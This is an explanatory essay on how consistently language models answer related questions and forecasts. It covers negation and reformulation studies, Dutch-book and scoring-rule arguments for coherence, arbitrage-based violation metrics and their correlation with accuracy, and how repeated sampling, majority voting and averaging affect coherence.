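Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". If X and Y were equal, "no" would be right both times, so the researchers removed ties and ambiguous comparisons, leaving 4,834 pairs. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered "no", correctly. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in 63% of samples. In one response it reasoned from the hemispheres, and in another it claimed that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

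The reported rates range from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. They understate how often the models contradicted themselves, because the researchers were looking for biased reasoning and counted only large, systematic failures. A pair counted if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error fitted a general bias towards yes or no. Unlike a pure consistency check, this criterion requires knowing the correct answers.

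Rates are much higher for negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city other than Madrid is correct. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and counted how often the model repeated its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

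The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask questions like these, and a model might treat the "not" as a slip. The result is therefore probably weak evidence about ordinary negated questions. But it is evidence against the idea that models are less likely to contradict their confident answers, because the open models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these models and found that the negation suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative. When the suppression is too weak, the model gives the original answer again.

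Hu and colleagues ran the chess checks on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees. Each model rated the original and rotated positions within 300 centipawns (roughly the value of a knight) of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. Some pairs weren't perfectly equivalent, because 223 of the original positions allowed castling and the rotated ones didn't. But the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish rated almost equally, so this difference can't explain much of the failure.

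The models' explanations suggest that they misread the board. In hundreds of responses, they rejected a legal rotated position, claiming that one side had more than one king. The models received each position as a line of letters and digits, and rotation reverses the order of the squares. When GPT-5.1 instead rated the same position once in that notation and once described in words, its two ratings were within 300 centipawns of each other in 97.4% of pairs. The low scores on rotation therefore reflect errors in reading the notation more than errors in judging chess positions. Extended reasoning might also have helped, but five of the six models ran without it.

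False violations are a particular worry with negation, because it is easy to change more than the truth of a sentence when rewriting it. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) studied simulations in which language models play people who exchange opinions. The small open model Qwen3-4B gave claims and their opposites probabilities that added up to 1.18 on average. Some of the negations Imel and Qi wrote for a further test on real fact-checking claims differed from the originals in tense or in how definite they were. They therefore built 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, so that they could ask about each outcome without using the word "not".

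All three small models that Imel and Qi tested failed this version too. The violations were two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase, so faulty negations can't fully explain them. Imel and Qi also point out that a model that always answers 50% would be perfectly consistent. Its Brier score would be 0.25 on every question, the same as for someone who knows nothing.

The clearest results for yes-or-no questions come from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026). Gu and Chen wrote 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each. In one family of questions, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining. The basic question is whether the ground is wet, and one reformulation is whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

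| Model | Basic question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the right-hand column "family consistency", but it measures correctness on all five questions. A model would fail even if its five wrong answers were consistent with each other. The two columns still put bounds on how often a model contradicts itself, because its answers conflict if it gets the basic question right and any of the others wrong. GPT-5.4-mini got the basic question right in 98.9% of families and all five right in 60.3%, so it contradicted itself in at least 38.6%. In the 1.1% where it got the basic question wrong, its answers may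 or may not conflict, so the upper bound is 39.7%.

Some of these conflicts could come from the wording. Another reformulation is "Is the ground not wet?" The correct answer in the key is "no", meaning that the ground is wet, but in everyday English "no" could just as easily mean that it isn't. Gu and Chen checked every family by hand but didn't measure whether different readers agreed. Still, GPT-5.4-mini was right on 94.6% of reformulations of this type, so the ambiguity can explain only a small part of its failures. It did worse on double negation (84.6%) and contrapositives (72.4%). A contrapositive turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

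Despite o4-mini's strong result, Lin and colleagues found that it struggled to keep its answers consistent on simple questions about time, space and family relationships.

For GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort left the total unchanged because two large effects cancelled out. On questions with stacked negations, the share of families with all five answers right rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%. The model had started to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions that had a definite answer, 119 times out of 250. Under the test's rules, that answer should stay the same in every reformulation, so GPT-5.4 could have given it all 250 times without breaking a rule, even though every answer would have been wrong.

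## Measuring incoherent forecasts and comparing them with accuracy

A model that gives inflation below 3% a probability of 70% and inflation below 4% a probability of 60% is incoherent, because any inflation rate below 3% is also below 4%. A model that gives 61% and 60% is incoherent too, but less so. To measure the degree of incoherence, we need to know what is wrong with incoherent probabilities when nobody yet knows what inflation will be. Philosophers and statisticians have given two answers, one about bets and one about accuracy.

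### A guaranteed loss

Suppose the official treats the model's probabilities as fair prices and will buy or sell at them. A ticket that pays $1 if inflation is below 3% then costs 70 cents, and one that pays $1 if inflation is below 4% costs 60 cents. A bettor sells her the 3% ticket and buys the 4% ticket from her, which puts him 10 cents ahead before the inflation figure is known.

| Inflation in 2028 | Bettor pays out on the 3% ticket | Bettor collects on the 4% ticket | Bettor's profit |
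|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| From 3% to just below 4% | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| 4% or higher | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against language models, gives the general formula for the payoff to the side that uses the prices:

Π(θ) = Σ sⱼ (1{θ ∈ Hⱼ} − qⱼ).

Here qⱼ is the price of a ticket on event Hⱼ, and sⱼ is the number of tickets bought (negative for tickets sold). The term 1{θ ∈ Hⱼ} is 1 if Hⱼ happens in outcome θ and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book exists if some choice of the sⱼ makes Π negative in every outcome. In the example, the official has s = 1 for the 3% ticket and s = −1 for the 4% ticket, and her payoff is −$0.10 at best.

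The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Dutch book theorem states that prices violating the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

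The argument has well-known weaknesses as a reason to avoid incoherence. The official could refuse to bet. The bettor could also take the wrong side of both trades by mistake, and the official would then be certain to gain 10 cents. Someone who asks a model for forecasts but never bets on them loses nothing to a bettor. The possible loss is better understood as a sign that the two prices imply conflicting values for the same prospects.

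The encyclopedia also describes cases in which incoherence seems reasonable. The laws of probability require a probability of 100% for every logical truth, including unproved ones. A mathematician who gives an unproved statement 50% may be judging her evidence well, but if the statement is a logical truth, she is open to a Dutch book. The same reasoning could excuse incoherence in a consistency check built on difficult mathematics, but not in the inflation forecasts, where the logic is obvious.

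### A better score whatever happens

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that the Dutch book argument concerns prudence, not truth. He argued that incoherent probabilities are also less accurate than they could be. Unlike a plain belief, which is either right or wrong, a probability can be more or less accurate, so giving 80% to something true is more accurate than giving it 60%.

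Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.7. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.9. The table shows the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors, and the same sum for two coherent pairs.

| Event and negation | Total if the event happens | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 (incoherent) | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

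The pair 0.25 and 0.75 has a lower total than the incoherent pair in both cases, so in the standard terminology it "dominates" that pair. The model could therefore have scored better without knowing anything more about the event.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1974 that this is always possible when squared error measures accuracy. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that he used "coherence" both for prices that avoid a sure loss and for forecasts that no rival dominates. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because she would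 expect an error of 0.48 if she reports 0.6 but only 0.47 if she reports 0.65.

For any finite list of events and any such rule, Predd and colleagues proved that:

- if a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a better total score in every possible outcome;
- if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

A drawing shows why this works for squared errors. Each forecast is a point, with the probability of the event on the horizontal axis and that of its negation on the vertical axis. The two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The forecast (0.2, 0.7) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.25, 0.75). By Pythagoras' theorem, this nearest point is closer to both ends of the line than the original forecast is. The squared distance between the two forecasts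 is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is how much the total falls in each column. With more questions, the line becomes a solid shape with a possible outcome at each corner, and the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the original forecast is.

The guaranteed improvement is small. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 + d, the repair lowers the Brier score for the pair by d²/4. That is 0.0025 for a gap of 10 percentage points and 0.01 for a gap of 20. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the improvement from removing even a large contradiction is small compared with the difference between uninformed and good forecasts.

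Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. Joyce tried to derive the result from conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet. Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of those conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. The dispute matters less to an official who has already decided to judge forecasts by their Brier scores, because the theorem applies to that score whether or not Joyce's conditions are sound.

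### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats the incoherent one. If the event doesn't happen, the incoherent pair of 0.2 and 0.7 has a total of 0.13, while the coherent pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a total of 1.62. Choosing between 0.25 and 0.9 for the event takes evidence about the event, because both forecasts belong to coherent pairs and neither pair dominates the other.

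The guarantee also covers only the total error over all the questions. If the repair changes the forecasts for an event and its negation from 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.25 and 0.75, and the event happens, the squared error on the event falls from 0.64 to 0.5625, but the error on the negation rises from 0.49 to 0.5625. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast for the event gets worse and the forecast for the negation gets better. So the repair may give a worse forecast to an official who cares about only one of the questions.

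### Putting a price on a violation

A Dutch book shows that probabilities are incoherent but doesn't measure how incoherent they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who assigns 51% to both a statement and its negation. She will pay $1.02 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1, so she loses two cents. A bettor who sells her a million such pairs makes $20,000. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test because multiplying all the bets by the same number can make any sure profit as large as the bettor likes.

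Paleka and colleagues limit the profit by having the bettor trade with a market maker, who always quotes a price and adjusts it as people trade. A bettor who moves the price of a ticket from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. The bettor picks new prices for all the related questions to maximize the profit he is guaranteed whatever the outcomes. That maximum is the arbitrage metric, V.

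Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The bettor moves both prices to 0.5. If the event happens, he loses 0.182 on the first ticket (ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182) and gains 0.223 on the second (ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223), for a profit of 0.041. By symmetry, he makes the same profit if the event doesn't happen.

For any probabilities a for an event and b for its negation, the formula is

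V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If b = 1 − a, the two square roots are a and 1 − a, which add up to 1, so V is 0. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, and V is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a violation if V is 0.01 or more. Doubling the excess of a + b over 1 from 10 to 20 percentage points roughly quadruples V, from 0.01 to 0.04.

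The metric also penalises gaps more heavily near 0% and 100%. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but its V is 0.057. This seems right, because moving from 1% to 11% changes the odds from 99 to 1 against to about 8 to 1 against. The official's forecasts of 70% and 60% for the two inflation questions have a V of 0.011, so they barely count as a violation.

The second measure in the paper, the frequentist metric, asks whether random noise could explain the gap. Imagine a forecaster with a perfectly coherent picture of the world who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs. If she runs separate simulations for each question, her forecasts will differ slightly from the exact probabilities and so from each other. The metric divides the gap by the amount of noise to expect from such a forecaster. For negation, it is

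v = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ).

The threshold is 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% confidence level with 400 simulations. A pair of 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and passes, while a pair of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143 and fails. The researchers chose 400 to match the threshold of the arbitrage metric, not to reflect how much any real model's answers vary.

Both thresholds are strict, and the models of 2024 often exceeded them. By the arbitrage metric, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini violated the negation rule on 58% of one set of questions and 52% of another. It violated the paraphrase rule about as often (56% and 53%), so difficulty with the word "not" probably explains few of the negation violations. Unstable answers or sensitivity to wording could cause both kinds of violation. On the checks for 2028, which nobody can score yet, GPT-4o violated the negation rule 49% of the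 time but the Consequence rule only 7%. The Consequence rule is easier to satisfy because it requires only that one number be no larger than another, while negation requires two numbers to add up to exactly 1.

### Whether consistent models forecast better

If models with fewer consistency violations also made more accurate forecasts, people could compare models without waiting for the outcomes. To test this, Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles or adapted from such questions. All the questions had answers by late August 2024 and concerned events that happened after every model's training data ended.

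The study used 15 forecasters built from eight models, most of which were run both with and without a chain of thought, and asked each forecaster related questions one at a time. The table gives the ten rules in plain words, with P and Q standing for events or their probabilities. The last two columns show the correlation between the average arbitrage metric and the Brier score across forecasters. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

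| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P have the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | P + Q equals "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is at most P, at most Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least P, at least Q, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
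| But | "P or Q" equals P + "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | P × "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the chance of Q and of not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are moderate, and somewhat higher with the frequentist metric (0.85 and 0.66). The correlations for individual rules vary widely. Paleka and colleagues write in their introduction that their metrics correlate positively with accuracy on both sets of questions, but three of the ten arbitrage correlations on the news questions are negative. For negation, the most obvious check, more consistent forecasters did better on one set and somewhat worse on the other.

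The conditional check, Cond, did best. Ten rules, two metrics and two sets of questions give 40 correlations, and the largest of these will usually be partly luck. But Cond's four correlations are all between 0.69 and 0.92, and those of the closely related CondCond are between 0.69 and 0.78, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model without a chain of thought, so at most 14 remained. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81, and one of −0.36 has an interval from about −0.75 to 0.21. Even these intervals are too narrow, because several forecasters used the same model, so they aren't independent. Leaving out the worst forecasters was cautious, since models that are bad at everything would have made the correlation look stronger,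 but it means the figures describe only forecasters that are at least as good as guessing.

General ability may explain much of the relationship, since a more capable model is likely to be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their results with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The arbitrage metric's correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, and with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. Someone choosing between two models may learn almost as much about their forecasting from MMLU as from all ten consistency checks.

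The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they provide some evidence that a model with fewer violations forecasts better, but they don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be good because it passed a check.

In 2023, Raj and colleagues also compared how consistently models answered paraphrased questions with how accurate they were, using TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Paleka and colleagues summarise the result as "little to no correlation". The choice of questions could explain this, because a model is likely to repeat a misconception however the question is worded. The two studies also conflict less than the overall figures suggest, because the correlation for paraphrases on Paleka and colleagues' news questions was only 0.13.

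### Always answering 50%

A program that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. It passes four more of the ten checks. For example, when P and Q are each given 50%, the And check requires the probability of "P and Q" to be from 0% to 50%, so an answer of 50% passes.

The program fails only But, Cond and CondCond. The Cond rule would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5, and the resulting V is 0.069, about seven times the threshold. On the news questions, these three checks also have the highest correlations with accuracy, possibly because a poor forecaster who stays close to 50% avoids violations on the other seven, which weakens or even reverses their correlation with accuracy. This explanation is a guess that would need a larger test, since the pattern is less clear on the questions from forecasting sites, where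 But has a correlation of only 0.20.

Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world, which is plausible for language models not designed to pass them. But a simple program could pass all ten by treating the basic events as fair coin tosses. It would answer 50% to each basic question, 25% to "P and Q", 75% to "P or Q", and 50% to "Q given P". The program would have to identify how a question combines other questions, but it would need no information about economics or politics.

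### Repairing forecasts with arbitrage

The new prices the bettor chooses in his best trade are coherent. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that tries to repair another model's forecasts. Given a question, it works as follows.

1. It generates questions that are logically related to the original, such as its negation.
2. It asks the underlying model for a probability for each question.
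3. It calculates the bettor's new prices and returns the one for the original question.

The resulting forecasts can still be incoherent, because the program generates a different set of related questions for each question it answers. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Combining neighbouring forecasts gives about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, which still conflict. Repeating the procedure on its own results brings the forecasts closer together but quickly becomes expensive. Using all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question. The researchers estimated that four levels of repetition would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini.

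They therefore tested only a few rules, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds. Violations are averages of the arbitrage metric.

| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule, before and after | Violation over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
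| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 (negation); 0.013, 0.001 (paraphrase) | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repaired forecasts became more consistent on whichever rule the program used. Repairing with negation cut the share of negation pairs that counted as violations from 43% to 9%. But it also made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate, and the average violation of the Cond rule more than doubled. Repairing with ExpEvidence reduced the average violation of every rule and slightly improved the Brier score, although the share of negation pairs that counted as violations rose from 43% to 53%. Paleka and colleagues report no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency on rules they hadn't targeted.

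This doesn't contradict the theorem that a coherent forecast can always do better, because the theorem covers the total score on a fixed set of questions and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the repaired forecasts. If a model handles negated questions badly, the repair moves its better forecast for the original question towards the probability implied by its worse forecast for the negation. The program also maximises a guaranteed profit based on logarithms, while the table reports squared errors.

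The slight gain with paraphrases may have little to do with logic either. For this rule, the bettor's new price is an average of the model's forecasts for the different wordings, after converting them to log odds. Averaging several noisy estimates often improves accuracy, and it could do so here whether or not the aim is to remove contradictions.

### Results for newer forecasters

Recent studies have reached quite different conclusions about how coherent models are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Like the arbitrage metric, this measure doesn't require the outcomes. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the incoherence ten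 times as large. Two testers could therefore get very different consistency scores for the same model by describing the events differently.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind the forecasting test Prophet Arena, reports much more favourable results, with most models scoring extremely well. It scores whether a model's probabilities are consistent when one outcome implies another and when outcomes exclude each other. The related outcomes belong to a single event, so a model that sees them together can easily make its probabilities consistent. Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately, so a model could not compare its answers. Prophet Arena also used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the logical relations, so any that it missed would not affect the scores. Whatever the reason for the high scores, a check that nearly every model passes is of little use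 for telling good forecasters from bad ones.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that tests on past events often suffer from temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Leakage could also make consistency look more useful than it is. A model that already knows how an election ended will give the winner nearly 100% and everyone else nearly 0%, which makes its forecasts both accurate and coherent. If only some models in a comparison have this advantage, accuracy and consistency scores will rise together because of leakage, which can't affect forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

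In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer forecasting questions generated from daily news and tested it on events from May to August 2025. They used a fixed news archive to keep later information out. The model's accuracy, calibration and consistency all improved, and it matched much larger commercial models. By contrast, ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts more consistent without reliably making them more accurate. A possible explanation for both results is that learning to forecast well tends to make a model's probabilities coherent, but making them coherent adds no knowledge about the world.

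Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made a language model's forecasts both more accurate and more consistent. They found that simple methods, such as replacing a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, can reduce accuracy. Instead, they trained a second language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and resolve the conflicts. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, this improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with document retrieval by 9.3% and reduced their measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. None of the other methods they tried matched both gains.

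The 9.3% reflects both coherence and any mistakes the second model corrected in the reasoning. If one response overlooks a central bank decision that another mentions, comparing the two can improve the forecast as well as remove the contradiction. For the official's inflation questions, it would help to read why the model gave 70% in one response and 60% in the other.

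## Combining repeated sampling with consistency checks

The official's forecasts of 70% for inflation below 3% and 60% for inflation below 4% each came from a single response. If she asks both questions several more times, she can find out whether the model usually gives conflicting forecasts or just happened to in those two responses. A model can answer each question much the same way every time and still give answers that conflict across questions, and its answers can also be consistent on average while varying a lot.

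### Four invented models

Suppose the official asks four models each question five times, always in a fresh conversation.

| Model | "Below 3%" | Average | "Below 4%" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and coherent | 54, 55, 55, 56, 55 | 55% | 75, 74, 76, 75, 75 | 75% |
| Stable and incoherent | 70, 71, 69, 70, 70 | 70% | 60, 60, 61, 59, 60 | 60% |
| Unstable but coherent on average | 35, 75, 55, 40, 70 | 55% | 75, 55, 95, 60, 90 | 75% |
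| Unstable and incoherent | 50, 90, 70, 85, 55 | 70% | 40, 80, 60, 75, 45 | 60% |

Asking the stable and incoherent model again only confirms the conflict. With the two unstable models, checking a single answer to each question can mislead her. For the model that is coherent on average, 4 of the 25 possible pairs of answers break the rule, including 75% and 55%, while for the unstable and incoherent model, 8 of the 25 satisfy it.

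Even the stable and coherent model can be wrong in every answer. Suppose the country's currency collapsed after the model's training data ended, and an ideal forecaster would now give 5% and 15%. All ten of the model's answers would then be far too high. The same can happen with facts. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and always says that the federal parliament sits there, it makes two errors of the kind that *Too Consistent to Detect* studies, and the errors are consistent with each other.

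### Repeating the question as a control

The repeated-question test by Fluri and colleagues uses repeated sampling as a control. It counts a strong violation when the highest and lowest of four forecasts differ by more than 0.2. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about 30% of the sets of four had a strong violation when the wordings differed, but only 6% did when the same wording was repeated. This comparison is the basis for the estimate that randomness alone explains less than a fifth of the violations.

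Each of the four forecasts was the median of several runs, three at temperature 0 and six at temperature 0.5. OpenAI's models varied a little even at temperature 0, and taking the median removed some of that variation before the comparison. Single responses would probably have produced more violations in both the test and the control.

The estimate of a fifth is rough, because 6% of 104 sets of questions is only about six sets, and two more would have raised the share to a quarter. Some of the other four fifths also come from wording and chance combined. For example, if a change of wording moves a forecast by 0.15 and chance moves it by another 0.06, the total can cross the threshold even though neither change would have done so alone.

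A higher temperature didn't reliably produce more violations. At temperature 0.5, GPT-3.5-turbo had fewer strong violations than at temperature 0 on paraphrases (22.1% versus 30.8%) but more on negation (58.9% versus 52.6%). Each median at 0.5 was taken over more runs, which may have offset some of the added randomness.

For the official, the control suggests this procedure:

1. Ask each question m times, in fresh conversations and with the same settings.
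2. Average the answers to each question and note how much they vary.
3. Test the averages against the rule, allowing for their remaining error.

If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers to the two questions, the gap between the averages has a standard error of

√( s₁²/m + s₂²/m ).

Suppose a model answers each question 20 times, and its answers average 68% for "below 3%" and 61% for "below 4%". If both sets of answers have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 points, and a 7-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If both standard deviations are 20 points, the standard error is 6.3 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

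Some small gaps come from rounding instead. Fluri and colleagues note that the models tend to answer in multiples of 5%, so the sum of two probabilities that should add up to 100% can be off by as much as 5 points. Rounding can't cause a violation in the inflation example, because rounding two numbers never reverses their order.

Averages can hide conflicts that matter to someone who asks only once. If the official relies on two responses that conflict, at least one is wrong, whatever the averages are. Fluri and colleagues regard conflicts caused by randomness as real failures in a model used for high-stakes decisions.

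A consistency check can also be too lenient about variation. Fluri and colleagues repeated some of their questions about records six times for each year. For some of these, they could get forecasts in the right order by picking one answer from each year's range, but they call this a very weak standard. Suppose a model predicts a 100-metre record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds by 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 by 2030. Picking 9.52 and then 9.50 gives the right order, even though a record of at most 9.55 seconds can't later become 9.58. They therefore tested the median for each year, which is stricter than accepting any suitable set of answers but doesn't require the whole ranges to be consistent.

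### Paraphrases as a borderline case

A paraphrase check resembles both procedures because it changes the prompt but not the question. All the wordings have the same correct answer, so the official can count different answers as a violation, or she can pool the answers and take a vote or an average. She can't pool her answers about 3% and 4% this way, because those questions may have different correct answers.

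Splitting a fixed number of calls across several wordings can give a more precise estimate of the model's average forecast over all reasonable wordings than repeating one wording. Suppose the model's average forecast has a standard deviation of 6 points between wordings, and its answers to any one wording have a standard deviation of 8 points. Forty calls on one wording give a standard error of √(6² + 8²/40), or 6.1 points. Ten calls on each of four wordings give a standard error of √(6²/4 + 8²/40), or 3.3 points.

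Fluri and colleagues tried to turn the paraphrase check into repeated sampling. They instructed the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and then answer that version. If a model rewrote all four wordings the same way, it would in effect answer one question four times. But the models didn't always do this, and strong violations rose from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 increase comes from only two sets of questions. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions also confused the models.

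### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting on each question separately can produce incoherent answers even if every sample is coherent. Let P be the claim that inflation will be below 3% in 2028, and Q the claim that unemployment will be below 5%. Suppose each of three samples answers three questions.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
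| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can produce contradictory answers even when every sample is coherent. For example, a model might answer a third of the time that P and Q are both true, a third of the time that only P is true, and a third of the time that only Q is true. The majority answers are then that P is true, that Q is true and that they aren't both true. Drawing thousands more samples will lead to the same contradiction.

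The vote shares of 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for "P and Q" are consistent, since all three could be correct probabilities. The contradiction appears only when majority voting turns each share into a yes or a no.

The problem is older than language models. Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986 in work on courts with several judges, and philosophers later named it the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no cleverer way of counting solves it in general. A voting procedure can't meet all of these conditions at once:

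- it works for every combination of coherent individual judgments;
- it treats all voters alike;
- it decides each statement only from the votes on that statement, using the same rule for all statements;
- it always returns a complete and coherent set of judgments.

The official could drop the third condition by voting only on P and Q and deducing the rest. She would then conclude that both are true, although in two of the three samples the answer is that they are not both true. She could instead count whole sets of answers and return the most common set, which will be coherent if the samples are. But the three sets in the example tie, and with dozens of questions few sets would occur twice.

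The first condition can also be relaxed. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majorities are coherent if the voters can be ordered on a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Coherent samples about inflation thresholds can be ordered this way. If she orders them from the lowest inflation forecast to the highest, the samples that accept "below 3%" are all at the low end, and so are those that accept "below 4%". No such order exists for the three samples in the table.

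Both theorems apply to voters who each judge every statement. When the official asks each question in a fresh conversation, each sample answers only one question, so no sample contains a set of judgments that could be coherent. The majority answers she gets can then conflict even on the two inflation thresholds.

### Averaging probabilities

Asking a model for probabilities avoids forcing it to choose between yes and no, but the kind of average still matters. Suppose each of three samples divides 100% among low, medium and high inflation.

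| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Sample 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.0 |

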